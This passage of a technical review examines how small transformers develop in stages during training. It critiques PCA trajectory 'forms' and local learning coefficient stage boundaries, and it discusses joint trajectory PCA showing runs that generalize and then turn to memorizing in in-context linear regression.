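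The paper's appendix defines a form by contact with a sphere alone, a much weaker condition. This gives three equations for the three coordinates of *Q*, which have a solution at almost every moment of a typical path in three dimensions. The search for forms therefore depends on the agreement between planes.

That agreement is a very strong condition if it has to be exact. Because $d_{12}^2 + d_{13}^2 - d_{23}^2 = 2(\gamma_1 - q_1)^2$, and similar equations hold for the other components, the first three derivatives of $(\gamma_k - q_k)^2$ must be zero for each component *k* separately. The first two conditions are

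$$(\gamma_k - q_k)\,\gamma_k' = 0, \qquad (\gamma_k')^2 + (\gamma_k - q_k)\,\gamma_k'' = 0$$

The first equation allows a score to keep moving if it equals the form's coordinate, but in that case the second equation makes its speed zero. All three scores must therefore stop at the same moment. Hoogland and colleagues say that some projections of the path have such stopping points but the path as a whole has none, so the forms they report can only be approximate.

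They derived these equations, plus a third, as a check on their forms, but compared only the first with their data. They found six forms, two in the language model and four in the regression model. For most of the scores there was a turning point nearby, so the speed was close to zero. They compared the remaining scores with the form's coordinates:

| Model | Step | Component | Path's score | Form's coordinate |
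|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7,000 | PC1 | 109 | 99 |
| Language | 17,700 | PC1 | −31 | −21 |
| Language | 17,700 | PC2 | 33 | 33 |
| Regression | 34,500 | PC3 | 45 | 45 |
| Regression | 106,100 | PC1 | 64 | 61 |
| Regression | 168,900 | PC2 | 68 | 63 |

The gaps are small compared with the whole path, which spans a few hundred units on PC1. But the score in every row was still moving, which would not happen if the form were exact. Five of the six forms have at least one such score.

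### A heuristic that training pursues for a while

Researchers often explain stages of learning with critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Training slows near one critical point, then speeds up toward the next, so the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus. The language model's loss had no clear plateaus, so Hoogland and colleagues proposed a toy model in which the path turns while the loss keeps falling.

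In the toy model, a network pursues a heuristic, an imperfect solution that small changes to the weights can easily approach. Let *J* be the subset of inputs to which the heuristic applies, *h* its outputs on them, and *f*\* the correct outputs. If the loss is the squared error, its gradient has three parts:

$$\nabla L = \nabla E + \nabla S + R$$

*E* is the squared distance between the network's outputs and the heuristic's outputs on *J*. *S* is the squared error on all other inputs. *R* comes from the difference between *h* and *f*\* and is the pull from the heuristic toward the correct outputs. If *R* is much smaller than ∇*E*, the network trains almost as if the heuristic were correct on *J*.

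Hoogland and colleagues also assume that *E* falls quickly and *S* slowly. The network soon gets as close to the heuristic as it can, while the loss keeps falling because *S* does. If the first three derivatives of *E* over time are zero at that moment, the path of the outputs on *J* has order-4 contact with a sphere around the heuristic. They interpret the language model's first form this way, as a rough preference for short words.

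The toy model shows that a network could turn around a heuristic without reaching a plateau in the loss, but it assumes a flat minimum, and at an ordinary minimum only the first derivative is zero. The condition on *R* is also hard to maintain, because ∇*E* shrinks as the network approaches the heuristic and *R* may not shrink with it. The neglected part of the gradient may therefore matter more than ∇*E* near the turn.

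The toy model also doesn't match the test very well. Its outputs can keep moving throughout, but the three planes agree exactly only if the outputs stop. The model starts from a known heuristic, whereas essential dynamics calculates the center from the path. Researchers would need separate evidence from the network's behavior to show that a center is a heuristic the network followed.

### Testing forms against a random walk

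The explained variances do not distinguish the language model from noise. Hoogland and colleagues report 56%, 15% and 7% for its first three components, close to the 61%, 15% and 7% of a long random walk. The regression model's shares were 65%, 8% and 5%, so its second component explained less variance than the random walk's. In both models the three components together explain 78% of the variance, compared with 83% for the random walk.

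The form criterion does better, at least for an ideal random walk. The scores of such a walk are cosines whose sizes shrink as 1/*k*, so its path is

$$\left(\cos a,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2a,\ \tfrac{1}{3}\cos 3a\right)$$

where *a* increases steadily from 0 to π. The obvious candidate for a form is the halfway point, *a* = π/2, where the arch in the PC1–PC2 plane turns.

| Plane | Shape at the halfway point | Center of osculating circle |
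|---|---|---|
| PC1–PC2 | vertex | (0, 0) |
| PC2–PC3 | vertex | (0, 0) |
| PC1–PC3 | inflection | none |

At an inflection, a curve changes from bending one way to bending the other. Its curvature is zero there, so it has no osculating circle, and the random walk has no form at that point. The random walk nearly has one, because its curves in the other two planes both have a vertex, and the centers of their osculating circles lift to the same point, (0, 0, 0). Someone who checked only those two planes would therefore report a form in pure noise.

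No other moment between the two ends qualifies as a form either. The curve in the PC1–PC2 plane is a parabola, which has only one vertex, and it has no cusp because PC1 never stops changing. In the PC1–PC3 plane, the vertices nearest the halfway point are 32% and 68% of the way through the walk, so modest timing errors would not create a false form at halfway.

The looser definition in the appendix fails this test. The squared distance from the path to the point (0, 1/2, 0) is 1 − (5/3)*u*⁴ plus smaller terms, where *u* = *a* − π/2. The first three derivatives of this squared distance are zero at the halfway point, so the random walk has order-4 contact with a sphere and would count as having a form.

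Requiring agreement in all three planes therefore protects against mistaking the usual arch for a milestone, but it also rejects some real stages. For example, a network that learns its probe inputs one at a time, at a steady pace, has no form, because its trajectory traces the same cosines as the random walk. The absence of a form is therefore weak evidence that learning was gradual.

Hoogland and colleagues write that the curves of a random walk should be "the null hypothesis" for essential dynamics, and that a turning point alone is not enough evidence of an important event. They plotted each score over time next to the scores of a simulated random walk with 5,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Many of the trained models' components resembled the random walk's waves only during certain parts of training. This is some evidence that the runs were not simply random walks, but it doesn't test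 whether the forms could arise by chance.

### Smoothing, noise and tolerance

With real checkpoints, vertices in different planes never have exactly the same timing or centers, so the researcher has to decide how much disagreement to accept. The ideal random walk clearly fails the test, but a short, noisy path might pass if the tolerance is loose.

Smoothing can itself produce vertices at nearly the same time in all three planes. If a path goes straight, turns one sharp corner and goes straight again, smoothing rounds the corner, and the rounded path usually bends most sharply near its middle in every plane. Hoogland and colleagues argue that simultaneous features in every plane are evidence against smoothing artifacts. Such features do suggest that the turn belongs to the whole path rather than to one projection. However, each score appears in two of the three planes, so the plots are not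 independent, and a corner caused by noise would show up in all of them. Centers are less likely than times to match by accident, but that part of the test depends heavily on the tolerance.

As a second check, they calculated the squared distance from each form they had located to every unsmoothed checkpoint. For the language model, these distances had flat minimums while the test loss continued to fall. The first form's range of influence was steps 6,500 to 10,000, and the second's was steps 17,500 to 25,000.

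Hoogland and colleagues define a flat minimum in the path's distance from a center as evidence of a form. This definition is too generous if the distance is measured within the three components, because almost every point on a path has a center from which the distance is briefly flat. They measured it in the full space of outputs, which includes movement outside those components, so a flat minimum was less likely to arise automatically. The flatness is still modest evidence, because they chose the center to fit the same path.

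Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a smooth turn look sudden, especially when the spacing grows during training. Olsson and colleagues plotted the training paths of language models with up to 13 billion weights and found a sharp corner. Hoogland and colleagues later saved checkpoints more often and found a rounded one instead.

To combine all these effects, researchers could simulate random walks matched to the run's step lengths and checkpoints, smooth them in the same way and count how many contain a form under a fixed tolerance. The calculation with cosines covers only random walks with equal steps, so it does not give the false-positive rate for a run with strong drift, shrinking steps or uneven checkpoints.

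### What became of the method

The final version of the paper, retitled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), omits essential dynamics, including the forms, the osculating circles and the reference to Amadei's work on proteins. The main text does not explain the change. It cites Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's work on random walks for the difficulty of studying loss landscapes through dimensionality reduction, but does not apply that criticism to the forms.

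The 2025 version still uses the random walk as a baseline, but in a different analysis. Hoogland and colleagues applied PCA to the language model's positional embeddings, the vectors that represent each token's place in the sequence. As training progressed, the plots came to resemble the curves of a random walk. However, PC1 explained 94.2% of the variance at step 6,400, far above the 61% expected by chance. They inferred that the embeddings lay roughly along a line, possibly a curved one.

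The 2025 version of the paper omits the forms but divides each model's training into the same five stages, with boundaries at the same steps. In the 2024 version, Hoogland and colleagues had located these boundaries from plateaus in the local learning coefficient and used the forms only as supporting evidence. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues still used PCA of outputs in 2025, on another set of regression transformers.

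## Stages and the developmental landscape in two small transformers

Forms were supporting evidence for the broader idea that a transformer develops in stages, much as an embryo does. A stage is a period of training in which the model undergoes one kind of change, such as learning which words tend to follow each other. It ends at a milestone, when a structure or ability finishes forming.

In 1957, the biologist Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a hillside of branching valleys. At the top, the cell can still become many cell types, and each fork narrows its options. Cells of the same type vary individually but pass the same milestones because the landscape channels them.

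Hoogland and colleagues applied this picture to neural networks. Two runs never follow exactly the same path, but runs of the same design often learn the same things in the same order. The developmental landscape is the common structure that would explain these similarities. Hoogland and colleagues avoid the term "phase transition" for the stages because it suggests a sudden event, whereas transitions in a developing organism can take days.

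The idea of a developmental landscape combines three claims. The weakest is that training changes qualitatively over time. A stronger claim is that these changes are discrete and that different methods would place their boundaries at the same points. The strongest is that a simple potential, a quantity that falls as the system moves, governs training. Gradient descent already moves downhill on the loss, so the strongest claim adds something new only if the potential is much simpler than the loss.

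### A pivot when induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues were the first to use PCA of training paths to study how structure develops in transformers. They ran a single PCA on the per-token losses from several models' checkpoints, so every model's path could be plotted in the same plane. The path of every model with more than one layer pivoted when its induction heads formed. The one-layer model, whose path did not pivot, is a natural control because an induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer.

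The pivot coincided with a bump in the training loss. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture in a way that moved the bump, the formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning moved with it. This is much better evidence of a change in training than the pivot alone, since random walks also bend. It shows that training changes character at least once, but not that the rest of training divides into stages.

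### How the LLC sets the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues used the local learning coefficient (LLC) to look for a whole sequence of stages. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and calculated the curve's slope against the logarithm of the step number. They put a boundary between stages wherever the curve leveled off.

The reasoning comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all possible weights and revises it as data arrive. It favors the region of weight space with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

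$$F = nL + \lambda \log n$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the loss in the region and λ is its LLC. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC 10 higher. The learner favors the simpler region until 0.01*n* exceeds 10 log *n*, at about *n* = 9,100. Around this point, its belief shifts to the more accurate region and the LLC rises. Plateaus in the LLC would be the periods between such shifts.

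Hoogland and colleagues say that the connection between gradient descent and Bayesian inference remains unclear. They cite earlier experiments on small autoencoders, in which both kinds of learning jumped between solutions and the estimated LLC also changed suddenly. They justify the stage boundaries in their transformers by examining what each model learned before and after each one.

They call a stage type A if the LLC rises and type B if it falls. The slope crosses zero where a rise turns into a fall, or the reverse, so these boundaries are easy to locate on the smoothed curve. Between two rises or two falls, the slope only comes close to zero, and the researcher has to choose a tolerance for how close counts as a boundary. Four of the eight boundaries in the two models depend on this tolerance. With a looser tolerance, the regression model gained boundaries at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000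 and 220,000, which would turn its five stages into nine. The procedure is automatic once the settings are fixed, but the number of stages it finds depends partly on those settings.

### Five stages in the language model

The language model had two layers and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main development |
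|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | frequencies of token pairs |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | use of position, common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads, in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | none found |

In LM1, the model learned bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another. These give the best possible prediction of the next token from the current token alone. Hoogland and colleagues measured the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the bigram frequencies in the training data. It was lowest around step 900, at just 0.3 nats above its theoretical minimum (a nat is the unit of −log *p* with natural logarithms).

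Predicting longer sequences requires information about token order, which the model gets from its positional embeddings. Hoogland and colleagues set these embeddings to zero at each checkpoint and measured the loss. This made no visible difference before step 900 but clearly raised the loss afterwards. During LM2, the model also improved much more on common sequences of three or four tokens than on ordinary text of the same length.

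The two halves of the induction mechanism formed in LM3 and LM4. In LM3, two heads in the first layer began to attend strongly to the previous token. In LM4, two heads in the second layer became induction heads, and in-context learning improved as they did. The second-layer heads had started to read from the first layer's output near the beginning of LM2, well before the change was visible in the model's behavior.

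The fall in the LLC during LM3 is small, and Hoogland and colleagues do not know its cause, but it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with five random seeds in a later version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, and found LM1 to LM4 in all of them. The last stage was less consistent and divided further in three of the five runs.

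Like the two-layer model, a one-layer model trained on the same data came closest to the bigram frequencies at step 900, when it also began to use position and improve on common sequences. But its LLC had already peaked at about step 400 and then fallen until step 900, so step 900 was the second stage boundary for this model but the first for the two-layer model.

### Five stages in the regression model

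Each of the regression model's training sequences contained up to eight examples of a random linear rule with four input variables.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | best prediction without using the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | in-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | specialization to typical inputs |
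| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | further specialization |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | none found |

During LR1, the model learned to predict roughly zero for every input. The rules average out to zero, so this is the best prediction for a model that ignores the examples. Hoogland and colleagues also trained models on a limited set of rules whose average was not exactly zero. These models' predictions were closer to those of the average rule than to zero, which suggests they had learned the average and were not just producing small outputs.

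As in-context learning emerged in LR2, the model got better at using the first few examples, but its predictions later in the sequence temporarily got worse. The benefit from the later examples stabilized at about step 23,000, where the looser tolerance adds a boundary.

In LR3 and LR4, the loss barely changed while the LLC fell by 56. The model kept improving on typical sequences but became worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Many weights in its layer normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, also shrank to zero. The shrinkage started in the final layer normalization and later spread to earlier ones, even though training used no weight decay. If a signal is multiplied by zero, the weights that process it next can take any value without changing the output, which lowers the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the LLC's fall but did not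 test it directly.

All five seeds of the regression model went through the same five stages, with little variation in timing. Together with the language model's results, this is strong evidence that training goes through stages in a repeatable order in these two settings.

### How well forms and boundaries agree

If the boundaries are real features of training, a method that does not use the LLC should also find them. Hoogland and colleagues used the forms, the points around which a model's outputs turn, as such a check. They concluded that the forms supported two of the language model's four boundaries and three of the regression model's four.

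The distances between forms and boundaries are hard to judge by eye because some stages are much longer than others. One way to put them on a common scale is to calculate the chance that a time chosen at random within the same stage would be at least as close to either end of the stage as the form is. This chance depends on whether time is measured in steps or in the logarithm of steps.

| Model | Form | Nearest boundary | Chance (steps) | Chance (log steps) |
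|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7,000 | 6,500 | 50% | 55% |
| Language | 17,700 | 17,000 | 4% | 7% |
| Regression | 2,500 | 1,000 | 8% | 50% |
| Regression | 34,500 | 40,000 | 28% | 8% |
| Regression | 106,100 | 126,000 | 46% | 30% |
| Regression | 168,900 | 126,000 | 44% | 63% |

Only the form at step 17,700 is a close match on both scales. The form at 7,000 is 500 steps from a boundary, but its stage lasts only 2,000 steps, so a random time would often be that close. The percentages average 30% in steps and 36% in log steps, compared with about 50% if forms and boundaries were unrelated. Six random times would average at least as low about 5% of the time in steps and 11% in log steps, so the agreement is weak.

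The form at step 168,900 is particularly hard to match to a stage boundary. It falls inside LR4, which lasts until step 320,000. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may mark a substage, but the extra boundary found with the looser tolerance is at step 220,000, which is farther from the form than the boundary at step 126,000.

Part of the disagreement may come from coarse measurements. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the regression model's LLC at 190 checkpoints, but used 5,000 checkpoints for the PCA. The evenly spaced LLC checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart, so the gap between steps 34,500 and 40,000 is about one interval, while the gap between steps 106,100 and 126,000 is about four.

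The match with stage boundaries looks better if each form is treated as a period instead of a moment. Five of the six ranges of influence, the periods when the path's distance from a form stays nearly constant, start or finish within 1,000 steps of a boundary. One of the five is a weak match, because it starts 800 steps after the end of a stage that lasted only 1,000. Three of the five start near a boundary and the other two finish near one. If forms mark milestones, it is unclear why some would do so at the start of their range and others at the end.

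The second language form has some support apart from its timing. At that form, tokens that repeat an earlier pattern were unusually common among the highest outputs. Induction heads, which had just finished developing, predict such tokens. The first language form is less informative because it is nearly the same as PC1, and Hoogland and colleagues do not interpret the regression forms.

The forms also come from only one run of each model, and different smoothing could shift both the forms and the boundaries. The later test with five seeds covered the LLC stages but not the forms. The evidence for the stages is therefore much stronger than the evidence that forms mark their boundaries.

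### Many components, each at its own pace

A simpler explanation for the stages is that some abilities need several components that are of little use separately. These abilities tend to appear late and then improve quickly, even if no landscape coordinates them.

Suppose an ability depends on two components with strengths *a* and *b*, and its loss is ½(1 − *ab*)². If both start at the same small strength and gradient descent takes very small steps, the product *p* = *ab* grows according to

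$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(1-p)$$

This equation produces an S-curve. Starting from *a* = *b* = 0.01, *p* takes 3.5 units of time to reach 10%, but only another 2.2 to reach 90%. A model with many such abilities would follow many S-curves at once, each with its own timing. These would look like stages if a few curves were large and well separated, and like gradual improvement if there were many small, overlapping ones. In the overlapping case, the number of stages would depend on how the researcher counted them.

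The language model fits this explanation well. Predicting common sequences requires positional information, and induction heads require previous-token heads, so these dependencies are enough to determine the order of the stages. The stages also overlap and are only roughly discrete. Some heads were already attending more to the previous token in LM2, and LM4 lasted 8,500 steps, as long as all the training before it.

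Hoogland and colleagues accept part of this account. They do not require milestones to be sudden, and they expect changes in larger models to be more gradual. They also suggest that the loss is a sum of terms, each with its own geometry. At a milestone, part of the model would be at a critical point for part of the data, even though the total loss keeps falling. Similarly, the gradient of the loss in the two-component example is zero at *a* = *b* = 0, so an ability that starts near that point stays there for a while as others improve.

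The two explanations therefore predict similar curves, but they differ on whether a few milestones organize training as a whole. The similar timing across seeds does not show which is right, because components with the same dependencies would also develop in the same order.

Falls in the LLC are harder to explain by new components, which should make a model more complex. Something must also be simplifying the regression model in LR3 and LR4, and the free-energy formula does not fully explain this. If two regions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC has the lower free energy for any number of examples, so the formula does not explain why training would visit the more complex region first. Hoogland and colleagues describe explaining these stages as an open problem.

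Other measurements of the loss landscape do not show the same boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the curvature of the regression model's loss, which leveled off near steps 20,000 and 120,000. In the first version of the paper, they counted two of the four LLC boundaries as visible in the curvature, but in the later version only one. They argue that curvature is the wrong measure because the steepest directions dominate it, while the LLC also responds to flat directions. That is a good reason to prefer the LLC, but it means the exact boundaries depend on a single measure.

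### Later maps and stage counts

Hoogland and colleagues narrowed their claims as they revised the paper. In the first version, they conjectured that training trajectories would remain simple on a large scale even in much larger models, and said that forms seemed to govern the development of both transformers. In the version with five seeds, they no longer claimed that the developments are universal and called the two models "case studies". They also left it to future work to show that changes in the loss landscape cause changes in the model, although they wrote in that version's title that degeneracy (the flatness that a low LLC indicates) "drives" development. In the final title, they replaced "drives" with "and".

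Other work also supports this order of learning. Olsson and colleagues found that fully trained models show a similar progression as depth increases. Models with no attention layers capture bigram statistics, while induction heads appear only in models with at least two attention layers. Hoogland and colleagues also cite Edelman and colleagues (2024), who saw a comparable sequence in transformers trained on artificial data from Markov processes, in which the next token depends only on recent ones.

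Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC for individual components of a model and for different kinds of data. This helps answer the argument about separate components, because it can show which part of a model is changing when the overall LLC changes.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applies UMAP, a method that places similar items close together in two dimensions, to measurements of how a model's components respond to different pieces of text. The maps gradually develop a recognizable layout, which the paper calls a "body plan". They show the induction circuit forming, along with a previously unknown structure for counting spaces. Each map shows the model's internal organization at one checkpoint, whereas essential dynamics draws the whole run as one path. Like t-SNE, UMAP depends on a neighborhood setting and can distort large distances, so the shapes need to be checked by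 testing the components directly.

*Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) compares language models with recordings of human brain activity and reports three transitions during training. The models' similarity to the brain rises as they begin to follow task instructions, falls while their accuracy on tasks stagnates, then rises again as they learn to solve the tasks. These three transitions are consistent with the five stages in the small language model, because the two studies measure different things in models of very different sizes. However, the number of stages in training is hard to interpret without knowing which measurement defines them.

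## Shared axes for a family of runs: a general solution that gives way to memorizing

Separate PCA plots of two runs are hard to compare because each run has its own principal components. Joint trajectory PCA fits one set of components to all checkpoints from all runs, so every path appears on the same axes. Carroll and colleagues adapted it from a method neuroscientists had used on recordings of neurons. They applied it to a family of small transformers that differed only in how many tasks their training data contained.

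In essential dynamics, which analyzes the outputs of a single run, the researcher has to work out what each component means. Carroll and colleagues chose a problem whose two ideal solutions have exact formulas, so they could mark both solutions on the plot and see which one each run approached.

### Two ideal solutions

Each transformer had 2.65 million weights and learned linear regression in context, like Hoogland and colleagues' regression model. Each sequence contained 16 noisy input-output pairs from one linear rule, called a task, with eight input variables. The network predicted every output. Each run drew its tasks from a fixed list of *M* tasks, with *M* ranging from 1 to 32,768 (2¹⁵) across runs, except for one run with infinite *M*, in which every sequence had a new task.

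Raventós and colleagues had shown in 2023 that trained transformers in this setting behave like one of two predictors. The general one is ridge regression, which assumes that the task's coefficients come from a bell curve around zero. It estimates the task as

$$\hat{t} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs, $Y$ is the list of their outputs, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise (0.125 in these runs) and $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula does not depend on the training tasks, so it works equally well on new ones.

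The memorizing predictor assumes that the task is one of the *M* on the list. It averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the earlier pairs:

$$\hat{t} = \frac{\sum_m w_m t_m}{\sum_m w_m}, \qquad w_m = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m^{\top}x_j)^2\Big)$$

No predictor has a lower expected error on the training tasks. As *M* grows, the list approximates the bell curve more closely and the two predictors become more alike.

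Suppose there is one input variable and the list contains two tasks, *y* = *x* and *y* = −*x*. The model sees one example, *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.5, from the new task *y* = 0.5*x*. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.5/1.125 = 0.44, close to the true slope of 0.5. The memorizing predictor gives the two listed tasks weights of e⁻¹ and e⁻⁹ and estimates a slope of 0.999. If the example is instead *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, from the listed task *y* = *x*, the memorizing predictor's estimate is almost exactly the true slope of 1, while ridge regression estimates 0.89.

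### One matrix for every run

The 512 probe sequences all came from one task. Carroll and colleagues built the lists so that each contained all the shorter ones, so every run with a finite list had trained on this task. Each checkpoint was one row of 8,192 outputs, and 24 runs with 2,203 checkpoints each gave a matrix of 52,872 rows. All the runs started from the same weights, so their paths began at the same point.

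After fitting the components, Carroll and colleagues calculated each predictor's outputs on the same sequences and projected them onto the plot. Ridge regression is one point, while the memorizing predictor has a different point for each *M*. The fit excluded these reference points so that the axes would describe only what the transformers did, though including the two dozen extra rows would hardly have moved the axes.

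The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance, compared with 76% for a single long random walk. Because the plot shows only these two components, a path that seems to touch a reference point could be far from it in the other dimensions. To check, Carroll and colleagues also measured the distances between the transformers and the predictors using all the outputs.

PC1 tracked each run's loss on the probe task, so it roughly measures how far training had progressed. PC2 tracked the difference between the memorizing predictor and ridge regression. The third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence had the most weight in PC2. A few examples cannot determine eight coefficients, so early predictions depend heavily on what the predictor assumes about the task. Later in the sequence, the two predictors give nearly the same answers, so Carroll and colleagues would have missed most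 of the difference if they had recorded only the last prediction.

### Three outcomes

The runs fell into three groups, with gradual changes between them.

| Training tasks (*M*) | Path | Final behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | straight to the memorizing predictor | memorizing |
| 6–8 | slight bend toward ridge regression | memorizing |
| 16–128 | toward ridge regression, then away | memorizing |
| 182–256 | toward ridge regression, then partly away | in between |
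| 362 or more | straight to ridge regression | general |

The runs with 16 to 128 tasks went through what Carroll and colleagues call transient ridge. They got better at new tasks, then lost much of this ability while still improving on their training tasks. Panwar and colleagues had already seen the loss on new tasks fall and then rise again.

The loss on new tasks reached its minimum at step 2,570 with 16 tasks, step 3,180 with 32, step 9,200 with 64 and step 14,700 with 128. These step counts understate the delay from adding tasks, because the learning rate rose steadily until step 50,000 and was almost six times higher at the minimum for 128 tasks than at the minimum for 16.

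Random walks also bend under PCA, so Carroll and colleagues accepted the bend in PC2 as evidence only because it coincided with the minimum in the loss on new tasks. This check is useful because the probe sequences all came from one training task and the test sequences came from other tasks. The bend also changed systematically with *M*, which is hard to explain as an artifact that affects every run.

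Each *M* was run only once, so the exact boundaries between the groups could shift with another random seed, and the results can't show whether runs with the same *M* but different seeds would diverge. However, three smaller transformer designs produced the same pattern, with slightly lower thresholds for staying at ridge regression.

### What reference points add

Olsson et al. and Kishino et al. had also plotted several models on shared axes, but without known solutions for comparison. They could see that paths pivoted or overlapped, but not what the models were moving toward. Including known solutions gives a component a testable meaning. If moving along PC2 brings a network closer to ridge regression, the network should get better at new tasks, and these networks did.

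The choice of runs still affects which differences appear in the leading components. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the choice between memorizing and generalizing is a principal axis of development. But they included many runs that ended at each solution, so a direction separating the two was likely to rank high. In runs with the same tasks but different learning rates, that direction might rank much lower.

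Another limitation is that each reference point must be a solution that someone can calculate. No formula gives the ideal predictions for ordinary text, although simple statistics such as the frequencies of token pairs can serve as partial references.

With two good reference predictors, PCA may not be needed. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, place each checkpoint on a scale between the two:

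$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(f,g) - d(f,m)}{d(g,m)}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the transformer, $g$ the general predictor, $m$ the memorizing predictor and $d$ the distance between the outputs of any two of them. The score is 0 at the general predictor and 1 at the memorizing one. Unlike a PCA score, it does not change when the researcher adds more runs or checkpoints. But a transformer equally far from both predictors scores 0.5 even if it has found a completely different solution, so the researcher also needs the absolute distances. Joint PCA, by contrast, can reveal differences nobody thought to measure.

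### How the checkpoint schedule changes the axes

PCA weights all checkpoints equally, so Carroll and colleagues tested how much the axes depend on checkpoint spacing. They had combined checkpoints taken every 100 steps with others spaced evenly in the logarithm of the step number. The first 10,000 steps contained about 7% of the linearly spaced checkpoints and roughly two-thirds of the logarithmically spaced ones.

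When they repeated the analysis with only the logarithmic checkpoints, the plots were similar. With only the evenly spaced checkpoints, the plots were quite different, which suggests that other kinds of variation dominate later in training. Some of this difference may arise because they smoothed the evenly spaced version less. The number of probe sequences mattered much less, and the results were fairly stable with 16 or more.

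All runs in a joint analysis must also share the same checkpoint schedule. A run with twice as many checkpoints would count twice as much, and the axes would tilt toward its path.

### Paths for datasets instead of runs

A joint PCA can also use one path per dataset instead of one per run. *Structural Inference* (2025) does this for a small two-layer language model. The coordinates are the susceptibilities of the model's 16 attention heads, which measure how each head responds when the data shift slightly toward that path's dataset.

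Three components explained 98% of the variance, with 85.8% on PC1 alone. This is not comparable with Carroll and colleagues' 27.5%, because the analysis used only 16 coordinates instead of 8,192, and all the heads contributed to PC1 in a similar way. PC2 was more informative because, in the second layer, it separated the induction heads from heads that handle common short sequences.

*Structural Inference* presents this as a check on a separate PCA of individual tokens at the end of training, which found the same division. The agreement is reassuring but expected, since a head's susceptibility to a dataset is the average of its susceptibilities to the tokens in it.

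### A changing balance of loss and complexity

The memorizing predictor always has a lower loss on the training tasks, so the puzzle is why a network would approach ridge regression first. Carroll and colleagues explain it with the free-energy formula, *nL* + λ log *n*, which weighs a solution's loss *L* against its LLC λ. If the memorizing solution has a loss lower by Δ*L* and an LLC higher by Δλ, a Bayesian learner prefers ridge regression until

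$$\frac{\log n}{n} < \frac{\Delta L}{\Delta\lambda}$$

For example, with a loss gap of 0.01 and an LLC gap of 20, the switch comes when log(*n*)/*n* falls to 0.0005, at about 19,800 samples. With a loss gap of 0.001 and the same LLC gap, it comes at about 248,000 samples.

This suggests a reason for the three groups of runs. With very few tasks, the memorizing solution is both simpler and more accurate, so ridge regression has no advantage that would lead a network to approach it. With more tasks, memorizing becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, and both changes delay the switch to it. With enough tasks, the switch would not happen before training ends.

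The formula cannot predict the actual training step, because nobody knows how to convert steps into *n*. Carroll and colleagues therefore tested only the predicted trends. They calculated the loss of each predictor and confirmed that the gap between the losses shrank as *M* grew. The LLC depends on the network's design, so they estimated it from fully trained transformers. Among the runs that ended up memorizing, the estimated LLC rose with *M* at first and passed the value for ridge regression at about the *M* where transient ridge began. Both results support the explanation.

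Above *M* = 32, however, the estimated LLC of the memorizing runs unexpectedly stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these transformers may have only partly approximated the memorizing predictor. The runs turned away from ridge regression much later with 128 tasks than with 32. If the LLC estimates are right, the shrinking loss gap must account for most of that delay. The estimates are uncertain, because the random sampling had not fully converged for some runs with few tasks.

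Carroll and colleagues also estimated the LLC during training. In some of the runs with a moderate number of tasks, it spiked near the turn, as the explanation predicts. With more tasks, the spike was weaker or absent. By then the LLC was falling in all the runs, which may have hidden the change.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, and tested it on an agent searching a grid for a goal that was often in the top-left corner. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed for the corner, and finally went straight to the goal wherever it was. At each transition, its regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) dropped sharply while the LLC rose. This supports the broad progression from simple to complex solutions,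 but here the more complex solution was also the more general one.

### Runs that never leave the general solution

The same formula does not easily explain the runs that stayed at ridge regression. As *n* grows, log(*n*)/*n* shrinks toward zero, so a Bayesian learner should eventually switch to memorizing for any finite *M*. But the transformers with 362 or more tasks showed no sign of switching in 150,000 steps.

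Carroll and colleagues consider four possible reasons:

- The network may be too small to memorize so many tasks. The slightly lower thresholds in smaller networks fit this.
- Training may have been too short. But with 256 tasks, the loss on new tasks was lowest at step 29,700, far from the end.
- The network may lose its ability to change. The threshold roughly coincides with the general fall in the LLC, when many internal weights may be shrinking to zero.
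- Gradient descent may simply not follow the Bayesian rule.

They do not settle on one. The LLC evidence cannot help much, because no run with a long list reached the memorizing solution, so that solution's LLC could not be measured for long lists.

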